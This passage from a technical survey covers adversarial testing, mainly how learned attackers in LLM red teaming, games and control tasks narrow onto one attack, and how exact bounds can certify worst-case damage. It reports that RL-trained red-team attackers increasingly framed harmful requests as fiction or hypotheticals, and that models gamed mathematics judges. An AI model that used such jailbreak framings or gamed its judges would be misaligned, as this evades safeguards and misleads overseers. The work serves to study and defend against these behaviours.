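On 26 requests held out of training, ADR fell to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. The share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt beat the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The share of successful training attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% early in training to 63% at the end. Variety increased at first in two of the runs. Some of the decline in ADR reflects longer prompts, which tend to score as more alike. Comparing prompts of similar length gives an ADR of 0.68 to 0.72.

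Before training, Tava had set a rule for abandoning degenerate runs. It would stop a run under any of these conditions:

- More than 20% of the attacks were invalid in each of the last three attempts at an update.
- Success within eight tries had once reached 50% but was at most 10% at each of the last four checkpoints.
- Each of the last six attempts at an update had too little signal to learn from.

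None of these occurred. The rule detects attackers that have broken down, but these attackers were working better than ever while they lost more than a third of their variety.

Tava's own stopping decision was less strict. The plan had not fixed the end at 24 updates. Tava decided to stop there partly for budget reasons, and after seeing that the whole margin of error was below the target of 0.75 in every run at update 22. In one run, the measure had dropped to 0.66 at update 16 and risen back to 0.83 two updates later. Tava acknowledges that stopping at a favourable moment makes the final figures look more certain than they are, but the decline is probably too large to be an accident of timing.

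### Narrowing against a frozen defender

The defender could be causing the narrowing, since it learns to block some attacks and leaves fewer that work. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this with the same models. One attacker faced a defender that kept training, one faced a frozen defender, and one learned at half the usual rate against a training defender. The success rates below are all against the original defender.

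| | Training defender | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

The attacker facing the frozen defender narrowed much earlier, so a changing defender isn't necessary for narrowing and may delay it. GPT-Red, a language-model attacker discussed later, also collapsed when it trained against a single defender. Halving the learning rate only postponed the decline.

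The attacker in the middle column trained against the frozen original defender, which was also the model used in the test. Yet its final success rate was lower than that of the attacker trained against a defender that kept changing. If the difference is real, the inner loop stopped at least 16 percentage points short of the worst case. The difference may be partly chance, because each setting had only one run, and the attacker facing the frozen defender had two abnormally large updates at the start.

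The reward seems to be the main cause of the narrowing. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. In the new runs, an attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the previous round had succeeded. By the end, over 80% of the attacks against the training defender began with the same four words. Over the last six updates, these attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for attacks with other openings. In several late rounds, training made those other attacks less likely because they scored below average, even though they often worked.

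Tava did not measure whether updates made particular attacks more likely, so this explanation is consistent with the records but unproven. Both studies also rely on one automatic judge and one similarity measure, and another measure, based on shared phrases, showed no comparable decline.

The second study was planned to run for 12 updates. At that point, the attacker facing a defender that was also training had lost only 11% of its variety, and the margin of error just included no loss. Anyone who stopped there would have concluded that training the defender might prevent narrowing, when it only delayed it.

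An attacker that narrows to one policy may be stuck on a weaker attack, or it may have found the most damaging one. The danger is that it stops sampling alternatives before anyone knows whether they could have become more damaging.

### What each remedy changes

The remedies act on different factors in the gradient, and the two-route example gives a rough idea of how much each can help:

| Situation | Chance of completing the long route in one episode |
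|---|---|
| Attacker has committed to the short route | 1 in 1,638,400 |
| New random start | 1 in 65,536, until it commits again |
| New random start, with no reward for the short route | 1 in 65,536, for as long as needed |
| Attacker must use the long route's opening | 1 in 16,384 |
| Episodes start after four correct actions | 1 in 256 |

A restart temporarily undoes early commitment but leaves the reward just as sparse. Withholding the reward for the short route prevents the attacker from committing to it again. The last two remedies make the reward less sparse, but the developer has to choose an opening or starting state without knowing which one matters.

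### Restarts and withheld rewards in a hockey game

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) compared restarts against withheld rewards at the games company Electronic Arts. The defender was the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26, and the attacker was a single forward learning to score. Each run ended when the attacker scored on 90% of its attempts or went 50,000 training steps without improving.

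The researchers first restarted the search 20 times with different random seeds. Nine runs ended with a snapshot from the left of the goal and eleven with a backhand from the right, all from similar positions.

They then trained attackers in sequence. Each started from scratch and got no reward for scoring with the same type of shot as an earlier attacker from within two metres of that attacker's usual position. Two sequences of ten attackers each found both of the original strategies and eight more. When the team first tried the method, six of the strategies it found matched weaknesses that human testers had taken hours to find.

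The researchers extended one sequence to 30 attackers, which took 48 hours. The first ten all scored often enough to count, but only three of the last eleven did, so they stopped. This is a sensible stopping rule for the outer loop, but the decline shows only that this method was finding fewer new strategies under this definition of "new".

To withhold the reward for a known attack, a developer has to describe it, and a bad description may leave part of that attack available or exclude a stronger one. One attacker shot from two positions depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots were outside the excluded circle around its average position, so later attackers could still earn rewards for those shots. Some attackers also scored without shooting, which the software at first failed to record.

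The two sequences also found somewhat different strategies. Fuchs and colleagues warn that a repair may not have worked even if a new search no longer finds the weakness, so testers still have to try the old attack by hand.

Withholding rewards also worked against the mathematics judges. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that had won an earlier run, the model found a different one, though it took 10 or 20 steps longer to start exploiting the judge. Tava lists several published methods that directly reward novelty in attacks on language models, but did not test whether they would have prevented the narrowing.

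### Starting points and curricula

Restarting from a different policy changes the resulting attack more than restarting with a different random seed. Lyu and colleagues' model used different tricks against the same judge, depending on which tricks it produced most often at the start. In Go, the attacker that found the gift attack started from an early version of the original attacker. A new starting policy can also give worse results, as it did for the Go attacker that started as a copy of KataGo.

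A curriculum that starts with an easier defender makes the reward less sparse, although no schedule worked reliably in Go. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the model exploited judges only when it trained on hard problems. On easy ones, its honest answers already received a reward about two-thirds of the time, so tricking the judge added much less. If the same is true of other attackers, an attacker that trains too long against an easy defender may gain little from looking beyond the first attack that works.

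### Populations and assigned goals

Training against a population of opponents is meant to give an agent more variety than a single opponent can. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, used populations to harden defenders in two simple games. In a laser-tag game, a new attacker needed almost twice as much training to beat a defender that had faced 80 opponents as to beat one trained by self-play. But training the opponents took about 80 times as much additional compute, and attackers that kept training eventually beat the hardened defenders on average. In a simpler game about reaching a target, having more than two opponents made no clear difference.

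The opponents in each population had the same network design, reward and learning algorithm and differed only in their random starting parameters, so a large population may have contained many versions of a few strategies. Czempin and Gleave suggest training opponents to be as different as possible, which might achieve the same result with fewer opponents.

Assigning goals produces differences more directly. AlphaStar's exploiters only had to win, whereas *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes exploiters that also receive goals. According to the paper, these exploiters are much better at finding weaknesses in the main agent and in the whole league. The complete system needed orders of magnitude less compute than AlphaStar, but it also gave agents a way to model their opponents, so we cannot credit the saving to the goals alone. The goals also have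 to be chosen, and an attack that none of them leads towards may be as hard to find as before.

### Taking the worst of several runs

Whatever varies between runs, the developer should report the most damaging one, because the average includes attackers that failed. *NashDreamer* (2026) gives both figures for programs that play two games with hidden information. The most damaging of ten attackers, trained with different random seeds, always showed a defender to be more exploitable than the average did. The same training method was the least exploitable by both measures. In one case, the average attacker did less damage than the defender's existing opponent, which the paper describes as a sign that the attackers had too little training.

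Other recent papers report the worst result from different kinds of search. For each copy of their grid-world defenders, Venkatesh and colleagues report the worst result over nine attackers and over fifteen, and again with no attack included as an option. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) reports the worst of 21 attack settings, which cover five ways of distorting what a team of simulated robots observes. Without protection, the robots' success rate fell from 95.8% to 2.5% in the worst setting. However, the attack that searches for its distortion in several steps has only one random start, so it can also stop at a local optimum.

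### When agreement is weak evidence

Many restarts can all end with the same attack even though a far more damaging one exists. Suppose each run has probability q of finding a better attack. Twenty failures in a row suggest that q is small. But q describes the search method, so it can be small, or even 0, because the method rarely or never reaches the better attack.

In the two-route example, if twenty attackers that had all committed to the short route each played another 10,000 episodes, there would be only about an 11% chance that any of them would complete the long route even once, and a single completion might not be enough to learn it. All twenty would score 0.3 damage, and their results would agree closely because they all miss the long route.

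The hockey restarts are a milder case. All twenty missed at least eight other ways of scoring, but they may still have found the most damaging ones, since later attackers had to avoid the best strategies already known. The two separately trained Go attackers show more clearly that a search can get stuck on a weaker attack, since both levelled off far below what attacker 9 achieved against the same defender.

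Agreement between runs is stronger evidence when the runs have less in common. If one learning algorithm misses an attack because of its update rule, another might find it. But algorithms that learn from rewards they happen to sample could all miss the same eight-action sequence.

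## How far learned attackers fall short of the true worst case

For a few defenders, one can measure how much a search missed. If the game is small enough, researchers can compute the most damaging policy exactly and compare it with the learned attacker. In larger games, someone sometimes finds a stronger attacker against the same defender. If α̂ is the earlier attacker and α̃ the later one, then

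[ max over α in Π of J(α, δ) ] − J(α̂, δ) ≥ J(α̃, δ) − J(α̂, δ).

The right-hand side is only a lower bound on the earlier attacker's true shortfall (the left-hand side), because the later attacker may fall short too.

### Learning a best response with search

Timbers and colleagues built a general-purpose attacker by combining reinforcement learning with a tree search. The design follows AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The defender is frozen, and the attacker can query its policy. Before each move, the attacker repeats four steps many times:

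1. Guess the hidden information. In poker, the attacker draws a hand for the defender at random, giving more weight to hands with which the defender would probably have played as it did.
2. Simulate the game from there. The attacker tries moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried, and the defender's moves come from its own policy.
3. On reaching a position that is new to the search, stop and let a neural network estimate the final result.
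4. Use that estimate to update the values of the moves that led there.

The attacker then picks a move according to how often the search tried each one. The network learns from finished games to predict the result and the moves the search tried most, which improves later searches. Approximate exploitability replaces the exact maximum in the exploitability formula with this attacker's damage, so it is a lower bound on the true exploitability.

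The researchers tested the attacker in games where they could compute the worst case exactly. Against a defender that moved at random, it did 95% to 98% of the worst-case damage in Leduc poker and three sizes of Goofspiel, and 90% in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. Against defenders produced by ten iterations of CFR+, a standard algorithm for approximating equilibria, it found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact exploitability in seven small games.

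These defenders were fairly easy targets because Timbers and colleagues chose ten iterations to leave them exploitable. After more iterations, the attacker's estimates stayed close to the exact values, but the percentage of the true exploitability it found became erratic. If the true exploitability is 0.010 and the attacker finds 0.005, it is off by only 0.005 but has missed half the damage.

In Leduc poker, a defender that always folds and one produced by seven iterations of CFR+ have nearly the same exploitability (1 and 1.01), but the attacker learned to exploit the one that always folds much more easily. A developer who stopped both runs early would have wrongly concluded that the CFR+ defender was safer.

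### A greedy attack on poker bots

In no-limit poker, where players can bet any amount they have, calculating the exact worst case is infeasible. Lisý and Bowling (2017), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a much simpler attacker called local best response, which needs no training. It tracks the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the defender could hold, updating it by Bayes' rule after each of the defender's actions. It then values each of its own possible actions as if nobody would bet again.

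Let P be the pot, c the cost of calling, and w the attacker's chance of winning if the hand is played out. For a raise of r, let f be the chance that the defender folds, and w′ the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't. Then

value of calling = w · P − (1 − w) · c

value of raising = f · P + (1 − f) · [ w′ · (P + r) − (1 − w′) · (c + r) ].

The attacker takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no value is above 0. Suppose the pot is 10 chips, calling is free, and the attacker has a 40% chance of winning, so calling is worth 4 chips. If the attacker bets 10, the defender folds half the time, and the attacker wins 30% of the time when the defender doesn't fold. The bet is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5 chips, so the attacker bets.

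Lisý and Bowling ran local best response against bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. In the 2016 matches among the top three bots, the winning margin was always less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) Yet local best response won 4.0 big blinds per hand from Slumbot, which came second, and 3.3 from Act1, which came third. The competition results did not reveal that, in the worst case, both bots lose more than a bot that folds every hand, which loses only 0.75.

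The attacker's winnings depended heavily on which bets it could make and when. In this table they are in big blinds per hand:

| Attacker's options | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Hyperborean 2013 | Bot that distinguishes every hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 0.52 | 0.41 | 1.05 | −0.42 |
| 56 bet sizes in all four betting rounds | 0.76 | 2.43 | 0.62 | 1.61 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 3.76 | 3.30 | 5.06 | 2.40 |
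| Pot-sized or all-in bets, last two rounds only | 4.02 | 2.60 | 4.04 | −0.54 |

Giving an exact best response more options can never reduce the damage it does. But local best response won five times as much from Slumbot when it could not bet until the third round. It is greedy, so it bets as soon as the odds favour it, and loses if later cards reverse them.

The loss from attacking greedily is easy to calculate against a poker bot that always calls. The best response is to wait for all the cards and then bet everything on the better half of hands, winning three-quarters of those bets. With 200 big blinds at stake, this earns ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 when it could bet in any round and 49 when it waited until the third round. The unrestricted version therefore fell about a third short of the worst case, even against such a simple defender.

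The bot in the last column distinguishes every hand, whereas the other three treat similar hands alike to save memory. However, its strategy covers only pot-sized and all-in bets. The attacker lost money when it used only those bets, but this is uninformative because exploitability can't be negative. With 56 bet sizes, the attacker won 2.40 big blinds per hand, so testing the bot only with the bets it was built to handle would have missed this weakness.

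Timbers and colleagues later trained an attacker that won 1.26 big blinds per hand against Slumbot. This was more than local best response won without the waiting rule, but less than a third of the 4.02 that local best response won with it. The learned attacker used the same bet sizes and was free to wait, so the stronger policy was in Π. It had also trained on about 130 specialised processors. The comparison isn't exact because the learned attacker played a reconstruction of Slumbot, but this seems unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

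### Two rounds of attacks on AlphaZero

Results from the same learned attacker also understated AlphaZero's weaknesses at first. Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero in Go that had learned to estimate the winner in different ways. The weaker version won only 23% of its games against the stronger one. But the attacker won about 20% of games against the weaker version and about 40% against the stronger one, so the researchers judged the weaker version less exploitable.

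They then used a curriculum like the one in the KataGo experiments, raising AlphaZero's search in stages from one simulation per move to the full 800. The attacker's win rate reached around 90%, so the earlier attackers had fallen at least 50 percentage points short of the worst case. The ranking of the two versions may still be correct, but it rests on a 20-point difference, which is much smaller than that shortfall.

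### Exact answers in larger games

Researchers often rely on learned attackers because they assume that a game is too large for an exact calculation. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) made exact calculation possible for much larger games, with software that computes exact exploitability in five games with hidden information. The games are Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, compared with 936 in Leduc poker.

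A standard software library ran out of memory on all five games on a machine with 256 GB. The new software computed best responses on the same machine in 11 to 47 seconds. A developer should therefore check whether an exact calculation is possible before settling for a learned attacker.

With this software, Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning methods over 7,000 training runs. They tried 50 settings for each method in each game, with three random seeds per setting. They then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, which avoids the bias of reporting the luckiest run. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

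Overall, three general-purpose policy-gradient methods performed about equally well, and none of the four more specialised methods, including PSRO, outperformed them. In the four board games, PSRO's median exploitability across settings was at least 0.98, where 1 means a best-responding opponent wins every game. The 10th percentile, which marks the cutoff for the best tenth of settings, was between 0.72 and 0.80, depending on the game. Training each of PSRO's responses for longer raised the 10th percentile to between 0.88 and 0.97, probably because fewer rounds fitted into the run.

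These results cast doubt on many earlier comparisons. Most of the papers that Rudolph and colleagues list computed exact exploitability only in small games, usually Leduc poker. In larger games, researchers relied on learned attackers or on matches between the trained programs. A program does well in a small game by playing almost perfectly in a few recurring situations, but in a large game it must play well in situations that never came up in training. Matches can mislead because wins can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

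Earlier researchers may also have tuned policy-gradient methods badly. Results depended strongly on how much training rewarded randomness in the policy. The best values for this setting were between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01.

Rudolph and colleagues don't regard their hypothesis about policy gradients as proven. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested the original PSRO but none of its many successors. Their early trials also suggested that every method would keep improving after 10 million steps. They measured how exploitable trained players are, not how far a learned attacker falls short of the worst case. But because they computed exploitability exactly, a weak attacker can't make a defender seem less exploitable than it is.

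### Successive attacks on the same agents

The clearest record of new attacks overtaking old ones comes from control tasks. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) studies attackers that slightly alter what the defender observes. The true state s stays the same, but the defender sees h(s), which can differ from s by at most a set amount, and acts according to δ(· | h(s)) instead of δ(· | s). Each such attack therefore has the same effect as replacing the defender's policy with another from a limited set.

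Sun and colleagues prove that a most-damaging member of this set always lies on its outer boundary, where the policy can't move any further from the original in the same direction. The attacker therefore only has to learn which direction to push the policy. In their method, PA-AD, a learned "director" chooses the direction, and an "actor" calculates the altered observation that pushes the defender's policy as far that way as possible. In an Atari game with 18 actions, the director learns to choose among 18 target actions, which replaces learning to alter every pixel of an image.

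In PA-AD, the best possible director provably produces the most damaging attack. An older method, SA-RL, which learns the altered observations directly, has the same kind of guarantee. Both guarantees apply only to the best solution of the learning problem, which a training run may not find. In the Atari game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the undisturbed defender scored 21. SA-RL lowered this by one point, to 20. With the same number of training steps, PA-AD lowered it by the maximum of 42 points, to −21.

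Sun and colleagues then attacked simulated robots, including some that other researchers had hardened by training them alternately with SA-RL attackers. The table gives the average reward per episode, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Robust SARSA is a simpler attack that pushes the defender towards actions with low estimated value. The last column gives the damage done by the strongest earlier attack as a share of the most damage done by any attack.

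| Task and defender | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD | Share found before PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 | 84% |
| Hopper, hardened | 3,291 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 74% |
| Walker, ordinary | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 | 92% |
| Walker, hardened | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 | 23% |
| HalfCheetah, ordinary | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 | 100% |
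| HalfCheetah, hardened | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 | 38% |
| Ant, ordinary | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 | 79% |
| Ant, hardened | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 | 31% |

The earlier attacks had found most of the known damage to ordinary defenders, but less than 40% of the known damage to three of the four hardened ones. This is a serious problem for iterated training because the hardened defenders had learned to resist SA-RL, which made it a poor way to measure their remaining weaknesses. PA-AD has the advantage of using the defender's parameters, which SA-RL doesn't need. But the attack it produces is still a rule for altering observations within the same limits, so it was already in Π.

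An older attack can also be stronger than a newer one. Sun and colleagues trained their own Hopper defender against PA-AD, which then lowered its reward only from 3,449 to 2,521, while the older SA-RL lowered it to 1,529. SA-RL was also stronger against the ordinary HalfCheetah defender, although the paper's abstract describes PA-AD as universally better. A developer should therefore keep testing with old attacks after a better one appears, especially if the defender trained against the new one.

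More recent work finds stronger attackers by trying many more training settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tests each defender against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in typical earlier work. The settings that produce the strongest attackers against one defence are often ineffective against another, so testing a new defence with settings tuned on an old one may overestimate its robustness. The strongest of so many attackers also needs a fresh evaluation, like the best of many checkpoints.

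### An exploiter labelled as a lower bound

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) are careful about what their attackers can establish. They trained a program, Solly, to play Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hands. In small versions of the game, Solly played about as well as elite human players. The researchers then froze Solly and trained attackers against it for a million steps each.

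In the three-player game, the attackers won about 1.0 units per round against a very early version of Solly but only about 0.25 against later versions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would average 2. Dewey and colleagues call the attackers' score a lower bound because an optimal exploiter might do better. Using a network with hidden layers four times as large didn't raise the score.

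That test makes it less likely that the network was too small, but longer training or a different algorithm might still find a more damaging policy. The drop from 1.0 to 0.25 is ambiguous in the same way as the decline of AlphaStar's exploiters, because these attackers also had a fixed training budget.

### What this means for games too large to check

Learned attackers find widely varying shares of the worst case, so one can't estimate it by scaling up their results. SA-RL found about 2% of the possible damage in Pong, while the attacker of Timbers and colleagues found over 99% in some small games. The share also varies with the defender within a single game. In no-limit poker, that attacker won 99% of the estimated maximum from a bot that always calls, but against Slumbot it won less than a third of what a simpler attack had won.

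Testing an attack method on small games or simple defenders is still worthwhile, because a failure there reveals a fault in the method. Success is much weaker evidence that the method works, since a strong defender's weaknesses may be harder to find.

The published gaps may be larger than usual, because researchers are more likely to publish a new attack if it beats the old ones. But a gap measured against a later attacker is only a minimum for the gap to the true worst case. Nobody knows which of these two biases is larger.

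A developer can still conclude that a defender is unsafe if a learned attacker does more damage than the tolerance allows. But results from learned attackers alone aren't enough to prove that one defender is safer than another. Suppose the best known attacks do 0.2 damage to defender A and 0.4 to defender B. A's true worst case might be 0.9 and B's might be 0.4, in which case B is safer. To show that A is safer, the developer would need an upper bound below 0.4 on the damage to A.

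## Proving that no more damaging policy exists

An upper bound is a number U that no allowed attacker can exceed, so that J(α, δ) ≤ U for every α in Π. Together with a real attacker α̂, it brackets the worst case:

J(α̂, δ) ≤ max over α in Π of J(α, δ) ≤ U

If the two ends are within ε of each other, the developer can stop the inner loop, because no other attacker can beat α̂ by more than ε. The tolerance claim depends only on the right-hand end, U. If U is below the damage that the developer will accept, the developer doesn't have to find the worst attacker. The hard part is proving a U that is low enough to be useful.

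### An inequality that covers every attacker

Suppose the defender is frozen and the developer knows the rules of the environment. Let r(s, a) be the expected immediate damage when the attacker does a in state s. As before, P_δ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. Now give each state a number V(s) that is at least 0, and exactly 0 once the episode is over. If

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P_δ(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

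for every state s and every action a, then no attacker starting in s₀ can do more than V(s₀) damage on average.

The inequality means that the damage done so far plus V of the current state can't rise on average, whichever action the attacker picks. This sum starts at V(s₀). At the end of the episode V is 0, so the sum equals the total damage, which therefore averages at most V(s₀). This holds however the attacker chooses its actions, so the bound also covers attackers that remember the whole episode and attackers that nobody has trained.

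Many choices of V satisfy the inequality, and some give very loose bounds. *Bounding Procedures for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2011) explains that every solution is at or above the exact worst-case values. The exact values are the smallest solution, so linear programming can find them. If there are too many states to list, a developer can look for a V with a simple formula and accept a looser bound. *A Path-Complete Approach for Optimal Control of Switched Systems* (2026) builds its upper bounds from functions such as quadratics. It also shows that a scaled version of the upper bound is a lower bound, which limits how loose the upper bound can be.

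### The two routes, worked backwards

In the invented example with two routes, one can find the smallest V by working backward from the end. After seven correct actions on the long route, one of the four actions does 1.0 damage and the others do none, so this state is worth 1.0 to the attacker. The state after six correct actions is also worth 1.0, because one action leads from it to the state after seven. Repeating this step back to the start gives a value of 1.0 for the long route's first action, 0.3 for the short route's, and 0 for the other two actions.

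So V(start) is 1.0, and an attacker that picks the best action in every state does exactly 1.0 damage. The lower and upper bounds are therefore equal. The calculation, called backward induction, compared four actions in each of eight states, or 32 in all. A learned attacker has to find the long route by chance, but backward induction examines every action in every state, including states that no attacker has reached. The stopping proof of the double oracle algorithm relies on exact calculations of this kind.

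Suppose a developer tried to certify the short route's 0.3 as the worst case. If V(start) is 0.3, the inequality requires V to be at most 0.3 after each of the first seven correct actions. But the eighth correct action does 1.0 damage, which breaks the inequality. The developer can locate the missed attack from the state and action where the inequality fails.

Backward induction also works when actions have random outcomes. If each correct action on the long route succeeds 90% of the time, and a failure ends the episode, the route's value at the start is 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43, and it is still the most damaging policy. At 80%, its value falls to 0.17, and the short route becomes the most damaging. An attacker that had settled on the short route would have the same learning curve in both cases, even though it would have found the most damaging policy only in the second.

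### When an exact calculation can stop

When episodes have no last step to work back from, the usual method is value iteration, which starts with V = 0 everywhere and repeatedly replaces each V(s) with the largest right-hand side of the inequality over all actions. The values rise towards the exact ones, and an obvious rule is to stop when they barely change.

Stopping value iteration when the values barely change is another plateau test, and it can fail badly. Suppose an attacker can retry a break-in as often as it likes, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, and a successful break-in does 1 damage. The attacker will succeed eventually, so the exact value is 1. Value iteration gives 0.001 after one round and 0.001999 after two. A rule that stops when the values change by less than 0.001 would stop there, with an answer about 500 times too small.

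According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), nobody knew a sound stopping rule even for simple problems of this type until a few years earlier, and verification software used rules without guarantees. The solution was to compute an upper bound as well as a lower bound and stop when the gap between them at the starting state is below ε. In the break-in example, the upper bound would start at 1 and stay there, so the gap after two rounds would be 0.998 and the calculation would continue.

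Upper bounds can also get stuck above the true value. Suppose the attacker can do at most 0.3 damage from some state but can also wait there indefinitely. If V is 1 in that state, waiting appears to be worth 1, so repeating the calculation never lowers the bound, even though it is valid. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) extends the treatment of such loops, called end components, from a single decision-maker to two-player games.

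*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) iterates from below until the values settle, then guesses slightly higher values and checks whether they satisfy the inequality. If they do, the guess is a proved upper bound. If not, the iteration continues with a stricter threshold. Some guesses that are true upper bounds never pass the check, so a failed check doesn't show that the guess was too low.

A plateau test is sound if later damage is discounted, so that damage k steps ahead has weight γ^k, with γ below 1. Each round of value iteration then multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If the last round changed no value by more than c, the remaining error is at most c · γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.049 for γ = 0.98 and c = 0.001. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) derives error bounds for a broad class of such stopping rules but leaves errors made in computing each round to future work.

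Checking a finished V is much easier than finding it. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) presents certificates for any finite problem of this kind and a checker proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. With such a certificate, the developer must trust the checker and the description of the environment, but not the software that searched for the worst case.

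### Learning the rules from play

Usually the developer doesn't know P_δ, and the attacker has to learn about the defender by playing. The attacker's problem is then *best-policy identification*, which means finding a policy within ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − β, in as few episodes as possible. (Most papers write δ for the error probability β.)

Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a typical algorithm, BPI-UCRL. Each episode has H steps, with damage between 0 and 1 at each step. For every step, state and action, the algorithm records the average damage r̂ and the observed transition frequencies P̂. Working backwards from the last step, it computes

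upper value = r̂ + b + Σ P̂ · (upper value of the next state)

lower value = r̂ − b + Σ P̂ · (lower value of the next state).

The margin b allows for sampling error and shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n visits. An untried action gets the highest possible value. In each state, the attacker picks the action with the highest upper value, so it favours actions that do a lot of damage or that it hasn't tried often enough.

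The algorithm stops when the best upper and lower values at the starting state differ by at most ε, and returns the policy with the best lower values. With probability at least 1 − β, all the margins are wide enough at once. The upper value then bounds the damage any attacker can do, by the same argument as before, and the returned attacker does at least as much damage as the lower value. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) points out that only the interval at the starting state has to be narrow. So the algorithm can leave a state poorly explored if attackers reach it too rarely for it to matter.

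The two-route example turns out differently if the attacker knows that each action always has the same result, that a wrong action ends the episode, and that damage never exceeds 1.0. Any untried action might then lead to 1.0 damage, so each episode continues until the attacker tries one that fails. Three actions in each of the eight states, 24 in total, are not on the long route, so the attacker completes that route by the 25th episode at the latest. It can then stop searching immediately, because no policy can do more than 1.0 damage.

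### How many episodes a guarantee takes

The 25 episodes depended on a tiny environment without chance. In general, with S states and A actions, the hardest environments require on the order of

H³ · S · A · log(1/β) / ε²

episodes, whatever the algorithm. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the sharpest known result of its type. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps, ε = 1 (1% of the greatest possible damage) and β = 0.05, the formula gives about 30 billion episodes, leaving out a constant factor. Halving ε multiplies this by four, and doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by eight.

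*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithm that matches this formula up to a constant, but only for very small ε, below about 0.000005 in the example. For larger ε, the guarantee contains a term proportional to H³S³A, which at ε = 1 is at least a million times larger than the formula's value.

Their algorithm uses a training budget that is proven to be sufficient. For β = 0.05, it makes six separate training runs of a length calculated in advance and picks one policy at random from each. The runs are long enough that each of these policies has at least an even chance of being within ε/3 of the best, so the probability that all six miss is at most 1 in 64. The algorithm then plays more episodes with each policy and selects the one with the highest average return. Repeating the runs provides strong evidence because each has a known minimum chance of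 success, unlike the restarts of an ordinary learned attacker.

The formula can overstate the difficulty of a particular environment. Tirinzoni and colleagues give a bound for BPI-UCRL that is lower when bad actions are clearly bad, but higher when some policies rarely reach certain states. The algorithm concentrates on policies that look damaging, and these may explore the rest of the environment poorly. The general bound for BPI-UCRL still applies, so the developer can use whichever bound is lower.

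Stopping rules also differ in what they monitor. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020) directly bounds the gap between the best policy and the current one, and its algorithm stops when this bound falls to ε. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes algorithms that report such a bound before every episode, so a developer who runs out of time can still say how much more damage the best attacker might do.

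*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proposes an algorithm that repeatedly draws an environment that is plausible given the data and checks whether the current best policy would be far from the best there. The algorithm stops when it needs more than a set number of draws to find an environment where the policy is far from the best. This resembles training new attackers until none does better, except that the algorithm searches over possible environments, so it can take account of a damaging route that no attacker has followed.

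The number of episodes needed also depends on how damage is measured. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) studies a measure that uses an exponential function to give extreme outcomes extra weight. With this measure, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the greatest possible return. If the weighting parameter is 1 and everything else is fixed, raising that return from 5 to 10 multiplies the bound on episodes by about 150. A developer who worries most about rare disasters may need far more episodes than one who measures average damage.

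All these guarantees assume a small table of states. For larger problems, some theorems replace the number of states with the number d of features that describe them. Steier gives a rate of d³H⁴/ε², up to logarithmic factors, for environments in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. With d = 100 and H = 100, this is better than the tabular rate only if there are more than 100 million state-action pairs. Steier also warns that applying such bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network can give false confidence, because the linear assumption may not hold.

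### Confirming an attack and ruling one out

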